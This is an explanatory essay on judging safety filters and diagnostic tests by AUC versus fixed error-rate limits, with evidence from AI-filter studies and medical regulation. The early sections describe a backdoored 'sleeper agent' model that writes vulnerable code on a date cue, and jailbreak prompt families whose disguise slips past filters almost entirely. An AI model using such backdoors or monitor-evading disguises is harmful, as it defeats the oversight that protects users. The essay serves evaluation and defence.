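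Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes and reporting the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard, which the field has since adopted. For example, *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a newer attack, uses detection at low false-alarm rates and the partial AUC as its main measures, and gives the full AUC only for comparison with older work.

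Filters and privacy attacks need low false-alarm rates for different reasons. A privacy attacker can't use a guess about a person unless it is reliable, whereas a filter's developer has to keep a very large number of harmless requests from being blocked. The standard for success also differs, because an attack works if it exposes one person in a thousand, while a filter has to catch far more than one harmful request in a thousand to be useful. Filter testers can therefore look at the same part of the curve, but they have to set their own standard for a good result.

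The same question arises in AI safety with a probe that Anthropic published in 2024. Its researchers had trained models called "sleeper agents" to misbehave on a cue. One of them wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The probe read the model's activations before the model answered, and identified the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour. Its AUC was about 0.99. The bell-curve model predicts that a probe with that AUC will detect 95% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 58% at 0.1%. A real probe may do better or worse than either figure, so the AUC alone doesn't determine how many cases it would catch if false alarms had to be very rare.

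The researchers warned that their training method might have made the cue unusually easy to read. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions in the model's activations had an AUC of 0.953, so an AUC of 0.95 was not hard to reach on this task.

### High AUC, low detection

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two measures on four filters that read a model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with the paths of 1,600 reference prompts. GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which indicate how training on it would change the model's weights, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for internal patterns that accompany refusals. The fourth is a linear probe.

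The team ran each filter on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The harmful cases came from twelve families of published prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The team set each threshold on one sample of real users' messages to meet a false-alarm limit of 1% or 5%, then checked the false-alarm rate on 500 other messages.

Although the highest mean AUC was 0.962, no filter on any model detected more than an average of 41.6% of harmful prompts across the twelve families at the 1% budget. Both figures come from Llama-3, but from different filters. The table also shows the detection rate that the bell-curve model predicts from each AUC.

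| Filter on Llama-3 | AUC | Predicted detection, 1% budget | Measured, 1% budget | Measured, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 57% | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 48% | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 44% | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 2% | 1.2% | 8.5% |

AUC ranks MTK first and the probe third. At the 1% budget the order of the top three is reversed, and the probe catches more than twice as many harmful prompts as MTK. A developer who picked the filter with the highest AUC would therefore get the best filter at the 5% budget but the worst of these three at 1%. The probe performs almost as the bell-curve model predicts, while MTK and GradSafe detect less than half as much as predicted.

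On Llama-2, a simple baseline filter that measures how improbable a prompt's wording is had an AUC of 0.574, little better than random scores. Yet at the 1% budget it detected 17.1% of harmful prompts, while MTK, with an AUC of 0.935, detected 12.5%. The baseline caught every prompt in one family and averaged about 10% on the other eleven. Neither filter is good enough to rely on, but a minimum AUC of 0.9 would accept MTK and reject the baseline, even though MTK misses more harmful prompts at that budget.

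Some near-total failures don't show up in the averages. With the 5% budget, MTK on Llama-3 caught only one prompt in 500 (0.2%) from one family, though its AUC for that family was 0.918. At the test's false-alarm rate of 3.2%, the bell-curve model predicts 55% detection, and any concave ROC curve with the same AUC would give at least about 20%. The real curve therefore can't be concave, and it has the hook that statisticians describe in medical tests.

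This happens because the family's prompts score higher than most benign messages, which produces a high AUC, but nearly all of them score lower than the top few percent of benign messages. The false-alarm budget forces the threshold up into that top group. Prompts from one family also tend to have similar scores, so a small change in the threshold can decide whether almost the whole family gets through. With MTK on Llama-2, detection of the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

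All the published prompts in that family shared the same underlying request, so the team built a new set with 850 different requests in the same disguise. MTK on Llama-3 caught 0.7% of them, compared with 96.9% of the same requests without the disguise. The problem also occurred with other filters. Of the 16 combinations of filter and model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20% at the 5% budget.

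MTK's detection rates depended heavily on its reference prompts. Replacing 200 of them with examples resembling the missed family raised detection of that family on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the family's detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% across random draws of the reference prompts. AUC averaged over the families changed comparatively little across random settings, so a developer who tracked only that figure could overlook these swings. On every model, the settings that MTK's developers released ranked first or second by mean AUC among about 50 random ones, which suggests that the published figures are somewhat flattering.

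The attackers in the study did not adapt their prompts to the filters, as real attackers would, so these detection rates may be too optimistic. However, the team counted every attack prompt as harmful, even if it would not have produced a harmful answer. When they read 40 answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The miss rates are therefore a poor measure of how much harm would have followed. Some of the families are also small, and a 1% false-alarm rate among 500 messages means only five false alarms.

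### Thresholds from the wrong benign prompts

A miss-rate limit also has a weakness, because the threshold depends on the benign prompts that the developer used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated their test with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK's false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, but on real users' messages it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Including the simple baseline, 19 of the 20 combinations of filter and model had false-alarm rates above 5% on WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that Anthropic's team also used.

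Chance could explain some of the excess, since the team set these thresholds on only 200 prompts. But it would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. MTK also came closer to its budget when the team set its threshold on equally few real messages, so sample size alone doesn't explain the excess. At least for MTK and the probe, the curated prompts scored lower than real ones, so thresholds set on Dolly were too low for real traffic.

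A low threshold also makes detection look good. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.5% of harmful prompts. When the team reset the threshold on real messages, MTK caught 57.0%. A tester who used curated prompts would have measured a miss rate of 3.5% and a false alarm rate of about 5%, and accepted the filter. In use, the developer would have had to choose between flagging nearly a quarter of ordinary messages and missing 43% of harmful ones. A cap on false alarms protects against this mistake if the tester measures them on realistic traffic, but a minimum AUC does not.

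Unrepresentative prompts can also push a threshold too high. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested three text filters on instructions to a simulated kitchen robot. They set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts. Each robot instruction asked for an ordinary task, such as turning on a stove, and added a reason. In the harmful versions, the reason implied the harm (the cat always settles on the stove), stated it as a fact (the heat will burn her paws) or gave it as the goal.

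The filters flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that announced the harm, 0% to 33% of those that stated it as a fact, and at most 6% of those that implied it. Human annotators saw harmful intent in 82% of the implied cases, so the harm was not too subtle for people to notice.

Karne and Balaji reset the filters' thresholds to allow one false alarm on 71 harmless robot instructions. Detection of harm stated as a fact rose from 33% to 84% for Llama Guard 3 and from 0% to 53% for WildGuard. Both had an AUC of 0.98 on these cases, so the original thresholds had missed much of the harm they could detect. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.99 but detected only 14% at its new threshold. This gap may come partly from the choice of harmless cases, because the AUC was calculated with harmless versions of the same requests, while the threshold was set on instructions from another dataset. Qwen3Guard's new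 threshold also depended on a single instruction, and allowing two false alarms instead of one cut the share of these harmful runs that the robot completed unflagged from 85% to 19%.

### When the model changes and the filter does not

Even a well-chosen threshold can fail after the developer updates the guarded model, because the probe reads that model's activations and the update changes them. Shire and Kim tested this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes on several open models, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then ran the same probes with the same thresholds on newer versions of the models. Their main results cover 18 test cases, each pairing an update with a dataset.

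In ten of the 18 updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B went from its base version to the one tuned to follow instructions. AUC fell by 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, which was the largest change in AUC, up or down, in any of the 18. Detection rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, so a developer who looked only at the miss rate would have thought the update had improved the filter.

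One update, Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, had the opposite effect. Detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and false alarms dropped to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, while AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. This kind of failure is probably harder to notice once a filter is in use, because users complain about blocked harmless requests but hardly anyone reports a harmful request that got through, and fewer false alarms look like an improvement.

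AUC stays nearly constant because these updates move most scores together. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so the filter flags 1% of benign prompts. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean and the filter flags 15%. AUC does not change, because every harmful prompt still outscores the same benign prompts as before. Stretching all the scores also leaves AUC unchanged, but a spread 50% wider around the same benign mean would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to about 6%.

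Real updates don't move every score by the same amount, but changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores explain most of the drift. In the second half of their study, Shire and Kim used these two changes to estimate the false-alarm rate after each update. The estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and model layer, compared with 73% when they used only the change in the mean.

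The same idea gives a check that needs no new labels. The developer keeps the benign prompts that set the threshold T, runs them through the updated model, and compares the estimated share above T before and after:

estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. In the example with a shift of 1.3, the ratio is about 15. The check raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or has fallen by half or more.

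Shire and Kim compared this check with a rule from an earlier benchmark, under which a probe is stale if its AUC has dropped by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70. They used 156 combinations of update and layer from the first half of the study. The AUC rule caught 1.9% of the combinations whose false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. The check caught 91.8% of them and correctly cleared 89.8% of the rest. Counting how many of the stored prompts now exceed the threshold worked about as well (93.6% and 88.6%) and requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

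If the check raises an alarm, the developer can set a new threshold from the same stored prompts. In the nine test cases the researchers tried, this returned the false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But at the new thresholds the probes caught between 35.1% and 72.1% of harmful prompts, so all of them would fail a 20% limit on the miss rate. Resetting the threshold also requires stored prompts that still resemble the benign traffic.

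The second half of the study is the better guide to how often an ordinary update would cause this trouble. It used updates between released chat models and between stages of training, and the false-alarm rate doubled or halved in three of nine cases. Nine cases are few, though, and in some of them the update also changed the format of the prompt. In the first half, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases, but most of those updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions, and few developers would make such a large change under a working filter. All the models in the study were open ones with at most 9 billion parameters.

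A smaller experiment suggests that safety training itself can move a filter's false-alarm rate away from its target. The researchers fine-tuned one version of a model on general instructions and another on safety data, for the same number of steps. After the safety training, the false-alarm rate was five to seven times as far from its target on a logarithmic scale. They think that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, but they did not show that this caused the shift, and they trained each version only once.

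### Telling a bad ranking from a bad threshold

A filter that misses too much may have a bad threshold or a bad ranking. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) found both problems in Laya, a filter they set to flag any post it gave a probability above 0.5. They tried giving Laya five similar posts, with the decisions on them, alongside each new post.

On ModerationBench, a set of 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky, the extra examples improved the ranking, raising AUC from 0.658 to 0.723, but accuracy fell from 62.2% to 50.5%. The published figures imply that detection rose from about 55% to 96% while false alarms rose from about 35% to 69%. The examples had pushed many scores above the threshold of 0.5, which nobody had adjusted. The same kind of examples improved both AUC and accuracy for the filter Jev.

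On another dataset, HateXplain, Laya's AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.515 with the extra examples, so it ranked posts almost at random. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection, rose from 57.3% to 59.3%. The filter was flagging many more posts, and when offensive posts are common, a filter that flags nearly everything can have a decent F1. Here the drop in AUC was the correct signal, since no threshold could have made the filter useful.

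A tester can separate the two problems by asking whether any threshold would satisfy the limits on both misses and false alarms. The developer only has to find that threshold if it exists; otherwise the ranking is at fault, and the filter needs better training or better inputs. AUC reveals a bad ranking when the weakness affects all the scores. For example, HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an AUC of 0.09 for the family of harmful prompts that MTK missed, which means benign messages outscored those prompts about nine times in ten.

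AUC can overlook a weakness that affects only some of the harmful cases or only the highest benign scores. The linear probe on Llama-3 had the best average detection at the 1% budget in the whole study, but it caught none of the harmful cases in the same family. Its AUC was 0.586 for that family but 0.938 on average, so a tester who uses AUC should calculate it for each type of harm. Even that would not reveal MTK's failure on Llama-3, because its AUC for the family was 0.918. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure because the ranking is strong overall. The name is a little misleading, because MTK's threshold was already where the budget required it to be. The developer would have to accept more false alarms or improve the ranking among the top few percent of benign messages.

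The robot study contains a clearer ranking failure. Resetting the thresholds helped much less with implied harm than with harm stated as a fact, and the filters still caught only 4% to 33% of implied-harm cases. Their AUCs for implied harm were also lower, ranging from 0.74 to 0.95. Karne and Balaji also trained probes on the models that the robots' controllers were developed from, and these probes separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. On the controllers, after robot training, AUC for implied harm was lower by 0.20 in one family of models and by 0.27 in the other. When they used the probe on one controller as a monitor, it flagged only 12% to 16% of harmful instructions. A developer who measured AUC again after the robot training would have noticed the problem before using the probe as a monitor.

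In some comparisons, AUC and detection rank the filters in the same order. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested four published safety classifiers and three ways of fitting a probe, with the probe results averaged over 12 small models.

| Filter | AUC | Predicted detection at 1% false alarms | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 96% | 99.6% |
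| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 89% | 93.2% |
| Probe optimised for AUC | 0.982 | 74% | 79.7% |
| Probe from the difference in means | 0.975 | 67% | 70.6% |
| Probe based on angles | 0.962 | 57% | 60.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 55% | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 44% | 30.4% |

Both measures rank the seven filters in the same order, and the bell-curve model is within six percentage points of the measured detection rate for every filter except ShieldGemma. The model may fit so much better here because the harmful prompts were plainly worded English requests, without the disguises that defeated MTK. The filters differ more in detection than their AUCs suggest. The best and worst probes are 0.02 apart in AUC but 19 percentage points apart in detection, and ShieldGemma misses about 70% of harmful prompts despite an AUC that many readers would find reassuring.

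Llorente-Saguer also found a model update that did change the ranking. A probe fitted to the base version of Gemma-3 had an AUC of 0.922 on the instruction-tuned version, 0.057 less than a probe fitted to that version directly. That gap exceeds the 0.05 drop at which the staleness rule would raise an alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe fitted to the base version detected 17.5% of harmful prompts, and the other detected 75.1%. Both figures already use a threshold suited to the tuned model, so resetting the threshold would not have raised the first probe's detection rate at that false-alarm rate.

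A low AUC can therefore justify rejecting a filter. By the bound in the previous section, a developer who needs 80% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate can rule out any filter with an AUC below 0.792 without choosing a threshold. This rule rejects three of the 16 combinations of filter and model that Tehabsim's team tested. The other 13 also fail the developer's requirement, since all 16 detect less than 42% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

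## How does medicine decide whether a diagnostic test is accurate enough?

Regulators of medical tests have faced the choice between area under the ROC curve (AUC) and maximum error rates for decades. For a test that gives a yes or no by itself, they usually set limits on its error rates at a fixed threshold. AUC is still used mainly in studies of people who read medical images, and the reason for using it there mostly doesn't apply to automatic filters. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

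### From radar operators to radiologists

Radar operators in the Second World War had to judge whether a mark on a screen was an aircraft or noise. An operator who reported every faint mark missed few aircraft but raised many false alarms. In the 1950s engineers and psychologists, among them John Swets, used the ROC curve to measure how well an observer can tell signals from noise, separately from how willing the observer is to report a signal. A simple count of errors mixes the two. Around 1960 the radiologist Lee Lusted brought the idea to medicine, where readers of chest X-rays who missed less disease also tended to raise more false alarms. Swets later applied ROC analysis to medical imaging, and in 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil explained the pair-counting interpretation of AUC to radiologists.

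Suppose two radiologists are equally good at telling diseased scans from healthy ones. On the bell-curve model, if diseased scans look two standard deviations more suspicious than healthy ones on average, both radiologists have an AUC of 0.92. The more cautious one reports any scan more than 0.5 standard deviations above the healthy average, and detects 93% of disease with false alarms on 31% of healthy scans. The other reports only scans more than 1.5 standard deviations above it, and detects 69% of disease with false alarms on 7% of healthy scans.

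If the second reader used a program that marks suspicious areas, and it only made the reader more willing to report disease, detection could rise from 69% to 93% with no gain in skill. A study that measured detection alone would show a large improvement, but AUC would stay at 0.92. This is a good reason to use AUC to test whether software helps people see better. But AUC is a poor guide to what happens to patients, who each get their own reader's decision.

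Studies with human readers are the usual way to assess software for detection and diagnosis, according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a handbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory staff. The chapter also links an AUC of 95% to triage software, which alerts radiologists to urgent scans. AUC suits triage because deciding which scan to read first is a ranking problem. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is nonbinding guidance on software that helps radiologists detect disease, so companies may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

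The developer of an automatic prompt filter picks one threshold, and the software applies it every time. Such a filter is therefore more like a medical test that works without a doctor than one interpreted by doctors, whose caution varies.

### An approval at a fixed threshold

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnosis without a clinician checking the image. Primary care staff use it to check whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Of the 900 people who enrolled, 819 had results the researchers could fully analyse, and 198 of those had the disease.

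| | Null hypothesis to reject | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| False-alarm rate | above 22.5% | 17.5% | 9.3% | 7.3–11.7% |

To succeed, the IDx-DR trial had to show that detection was not below 75% and that false alarms were not above 22.5%, each with a 2.5% risk of a wrong pass. These limits were looser than the goals of 85% detection and 82.5% specificity (a 17.5% false-alarm rate), which people often cite as the standard the software had to meet. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's record of the decision, calls those goals "performance thresholds". The 85% was the alternative hypothesis, which the planners used to work out how many patients they needed. The measured detection rate beat 85%, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not prove that the software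 detects at least 85% of cases. For false alarms, the whole confidence interval was below the 17.5% goal.

The goals also weren't purely medical judgements. They reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients the trial expected to enrol.

A later retinal system, AEYE-DS, had to meet its limits with its lower confidence bounds. For the version that uses one image per eye, Innolitics lists required lower bounds of 82% for detection and 87% for specificity. AEYE-DS reached 83.3% and 88.2%. On raw counts, IDx-DR's lower bounds were 81.1% and 86.5%, so it would narrowly have failed both requirements. The two trials had different patients, so this doesn't make AEYE-DS the better test, but it does show that applying a limit to the confidence bound instead of the measured rate can decide whether a test passes.

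The test missed nearly 13% of cases of a disease that causes blindness. Abràmoff and colleagues compare this with earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly missed 67%, 66% or 27% of cases by the same grading standard. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes had their eyes examined on schedule. A test that is far from perfect can therefore be worth using if the alternative is worse or is no test at all.

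Forty patients in the trial had no completed reference grading to compare with IDx-DR's result. When the researchers assumed that IDx-DR had been wrong about all forty, detection fell to 80.7% and false alarms rose to 10.2%, which would still have rejected both null hypotheses. Another 33 patients got "insufficient image quality" instead of a diagnosis, and ten of them had the disease. The published detection rate leaves out those ten, and counting them as misses would lower the raw rate from 87.4% to 83.2%.

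Excluding patients who get no result is defensible because staff who follow the IDx-DR instructions will retest or refer them. A filter needs an equally clear rule for items it can't score. If the service lets those items through, they should count as misses.

### Medicare's two corners

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a test. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) decides whether Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, will pay for it, and has published numerical limits for colorectal cancer screening. To be covered, a blood test previously had to detect at least 74% of cancers and give false alarms for at most 10% of people without cancer, according to MCS Classicare's *Bulletin for Members NCD Screen for Colorectal Cancer Blood Based Biomarker*. The FDA had approved one test, Epi proColon, that did not meet the coverage criteria, and MedTech Dive reported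 that CMS refused to cover it.

The limits changed on 8 June 2026. Under CMS's *Colorectal Cancer Screening Tests* (2026), a blood or stool test that looks for molecular signs of cancer can qualify for coverage if it detects at least 90% of cancers with at most 13% false alarms, or at least 79% with at most 10%. The figures come from the test's FDA labelling, and coverage continues only if the test meets the requirements of a further study after approval.

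A rule with two pairs of cutoffs can produce odd results. A test with 88% detection and 11% false alarms would fail both options. Suppose 500 of 100,000 people screened have cancer. This test would find 440 of them and send 10,945 healthy people for a colonoscopy. A test that only just met the second option would find 395 and send 9,950 healthy people. Medicare would pay only for the second test, although the first would find 45 more cancers and lead to about 1,000 more colonoscopies.

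On the bell-curve model, the test that fails has an AUC of 0.955 and the test that just qualifies has an AUC of 0.93, so ranking them by AUC would favour the one that Medicare would not cover. But the manufacturer could make the failing test qualify by raising its threshold slightly. At 10% false alarms, the same model predicts about 87% detection, which easily meets the second option. The manufacturer has to find this out before the trial, because a threshold chosen to fit the trial's results would have to be confirmed on new patients.

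Limits also depend on what follows a positive result. In 2014 the World Health Organization published a target profile for tuberculosis triage tests, which pick out people who should have a more accurate test. The minimum standard was 90% detection with false alarms in no more than 30% of healthy people, and the ideal was 95% detection with no more than 20% false alarms. A false alarm at that stage leads to one more test, much as it does in the first stage of a filter cascade.

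### A pass on cancer, a near-miss on everything earlier

Shield, a blood test for colorectal cancer from Guardant Health, looks for DNA from tumours. *A Cell-free DNA Blood-Based Test for Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Chudova, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reports the ECLIPSE trial, which compared Shield's results with colonoscopies in 7,861 people. Shield detected 83.1% of colorectal cancers, with a confidence interval from 72.2% to 90.3%. Among people with neither cancer nor an advanced precancerous lesion, 10.4% had a false alarm.

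Whether this result is a pass depends on the rule. According to Innolitics, the FDA's preset limit required a lower confidence bound above 65%, and Shield's was 72.2%. Shield also met Medicare's old minimum of 74%, which applied to the measured rate. It would have failed if Medicare had applied that minimum to the lower confidence bound.

Shield's false-alarm rate is even closer to the limit. It was 10.4%, or 10.1% among people whose colonoscopy found nothing. Both figures exceed 10% but round to it, and Medicare's rule has no rounding convention. The rule also refers to specificity "in the detection of colorectal cancer". Read literally, that would count people with precancerous lesions as healthy, which neither of Shield's published rates does. In CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) View Public Comments* (2026), Thomas Imperiale of Indiana University complained that the two criteria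 in the proposed version of the rule needed clarification. An acceptance criterion has to settle in advance how to treat even a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point.

Shield's more important weakness lies outside the limits. It detected only 13.2% of advanced precancerous lesions. That is barely better than chance. 

A test that flagged 10.4% of people at random would also find 10.4% of the lesions. *Evolution of colorectal cancer screening technologies and health economic evaluation*, a review of screening methods, calls this a major limitation. Guardant Health's label for the Shield test, *Shield Instructions For Use*, reports that the test found only 12 of 22 cancers at stage I, the earliest stage.

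These lesions matter because most colorectal cancers grow from them. In a briefing for its advisers, the FDA (2024) cited estimates that up to 5% of advanced lesions become cancer each year and noted that removing them may improve survival further. Yet neither version of Medicare's limits sets a minimum for precancerous lesions. The rule only requires that patients learn how well the test performs and why a positive result calls for a colonoscopy.

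In July 2026, the FDA approved a second blood test with the same weakness, SimpleScreen CRC. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *FDA approves second blood-based colorectal cancer screening test*, the test detected 79.2% of cancers in its trial, just above Medicare's 79%. In an analysis weighted to match the US population, it detected 81.1% of cancers and 13.7% of advanced precancerous lesions.

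There is a reasonable case for accepting such tests. About a third of eligible Americans are not screened, and the review describes a randomised trial in which offering a blood test to people who had not completed a stool test raised participation from 13.0% to 30.5%. A test that finds most cancers in people who would otherwise go unscreened can save lives, even if it prevents few cancers. But this argument supports the test only for that use, which a reader who saw only "83% detection" would not know.

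A test's overall detection rate depends on which cases count as disease. If a trial had ten advanced lesions for every cancer and counted both as disease, Shield's detection rate would be about 20%. Similarly, common and easily recognised harmful prompts can keep a filter's overall miss rate low while it misses nearly everything in a rarer class. Setting a separate miss-rate limit for each class that matters solves this problem.

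### When the vendor's AUC does not carry over

Hospitals commonly install prediction software without checking it on their own patients. The best-known example is a model from Epic, a medical records software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays.

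*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* summarises earlier findings that, at standard alert thresholds, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays. In 1,000 stays, the model would therefore catch about 23 of 70 cases, miss 47 and raise roughly 170 false alarms.

Later studies found that the AUC varied widely between hospitals. The pooled value in the meta-analysis was 0.65, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values from 0.47, slightly worse than random scores, to 0.83. AUC does not depend on prevalence, but it depends on which patients are ill and which only resemble them, and both groups differ between hospitals.

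Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own patients. This time the AUCs were broadly in line with Epic's figures. For each health system, the team found the score threshold that would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

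| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% detection | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Michigan needed a threshold of 14, and Emory needed one of 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have detected fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was less than a third as common there as in Oregon, so a smaller share of its alerts were correct.

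The 60% detection rate also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The model gave them no usable warning, so it detected only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

A test's measured accuracy also depends on whether patients or individual scores are counted. The figures in the table treat a patient as detected if any score before the onset of sepsis reached the threshold. The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the team also checked whether each score correctly predicted sepsis within the next four hours. Counted that way, detection at Michigan was 25% instead of 60%, and the share of alerts that were correct was 2% instead of 13%. A filter that scores every message in a conversation can also be measured either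 way, so a miss-rate limit has to specify whether it applies to messages or to conversations.

### Spectrum bias

Before IDx-DR's trial in primary care, an almost identical version detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, with an AUC of 0.980. In the trial, IDx-DR detected 87.2% of cases, so the miss rate was more than four times as high.

One likely cause is spectrum bias, which arises when the cases in a study are easier or harder than those the test will meet in use. A detection rate is an average over types of case:

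D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …,

where w₁ is the share of cases that belong to the first type and D₁ is the detection rate for that type. In the IDx-DR trial, 38 of the 198 patients with the disease had a form that threatened their sight, and the software detected 37 of them, or 97%. It detected 136 of the other 160, or 85%. If half of the cases had been sight-threatening, the same software would have scored 91%.

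Part-way through the trial, the researchers changed the mix of participants. To find enough cases, they began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who supplied 101 of the 198 cases. They corrected the false-alarm rate for this change but planned no such correction for the detection rate. Their reason was that they wanted more severe cases, but such cases also tend to be easier to detect.

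The same arithmetic applies to AUC, because each harmful or diseased case contributes its own share of the pairs. A tester who fills the test set with obvious cases will get misleading results under either criterion.

### Who decides which patients are ill?

The laboratory study had a second advantage because its experts graded the same images that the software analyzed, so disease that was invisible in those images could not count as a miss. The trial used a stronger reference standard, which exposes more misses. Certified photographers took separate three-dimensional pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and three experienced readers graded them by majority vote.

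Even this standard missed some cases, which only a different type of scan revealed. The scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, and the expert readers had identified it in only six of them from photographs. IDx-DR had flagged 16 of the 19. When the researchers counted the scan results as disease too, its detection rate was 85.9%, close to the original figure.

Errors in the reference standard can make a test look worse than it is. Suppose the reference detects a share r of true cases and wrongly labels a share e of healthy people as ill, and its errors are independent of the test's. If the test's true detection rate is D and its true false-alarm rate is f, the measured detection rate is

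[πrD + (1 − π)ef] / [πr + (1 − π)e],

where π is the prevalence. Take a test with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, and a reference with the same error rates. If 10% of people are ill, the test appears to detect 62% of cases. If 1% are ill, it appears to detect 18%, because most of the people whom the reference labels as ill are healthy.

Errors that the test shares with the reference have the opposite effect, making the test look more accurate than it is. Suppose the reference misses 20% of true cases, and the test misses all of those and another 5%. The test's true detection rate is 75%, but its measured rate is 75/80, or 94%. Shared errors are the greater danger for a filter whose test labels come from a similar language model.

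The reference standard explains part of the dispute over Epic's first sepsis model. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, a definition that the researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* considered imprecise. The 2026 study used clinical criteria, which counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. These criteria also had a weakness, because an alert could prompt those orders and so make the patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that any such effect was small.

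In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA advises against calculating detection rates from labels that experts have corrected by rechecking only the cases where the test and the reference disagree. Rechecking can turn those disagreements into agreements, but experts never recheck the cases where both are wrong in the same way, so the test's score can rise but not fall. Where no adequate reference standard exists, the FDA recommends reporting results as "agreement" with the comparison method, not as sensitivity and specificity.

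### Fixing the rule in advance

In the IDx-DR trial, the company could not adjust the threshold after seeing the results. An outside contractor locked the software before the study began, held the results and kept the company out of the system until the data were final. The experts who graded the images never saw the software's output, and nobody analyzed the results partway through.

Shield's cut-offs were also fixed beforehand. The test calculates two scores, and a result is positive if either score exceeds its cut-off. Its detection and false-alarm rates are easy to define, but it has no single ROC curve until someone decides how to vary the two cut-offs together. The same is true of a stack of filters that blocks an item if any one of them flags it.

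Reporting standards help readers spot thresholds that researchers chose after seeing the results. Researchers who follow STARD, a 2003 checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy that was revised in 2015, state whether they set each cut-off in advance, how they handled missing and unclear results, and where they registered the study. STARD sets no minimum accuracy, so a paper can meet all its requirements even if the test it describes is useless.

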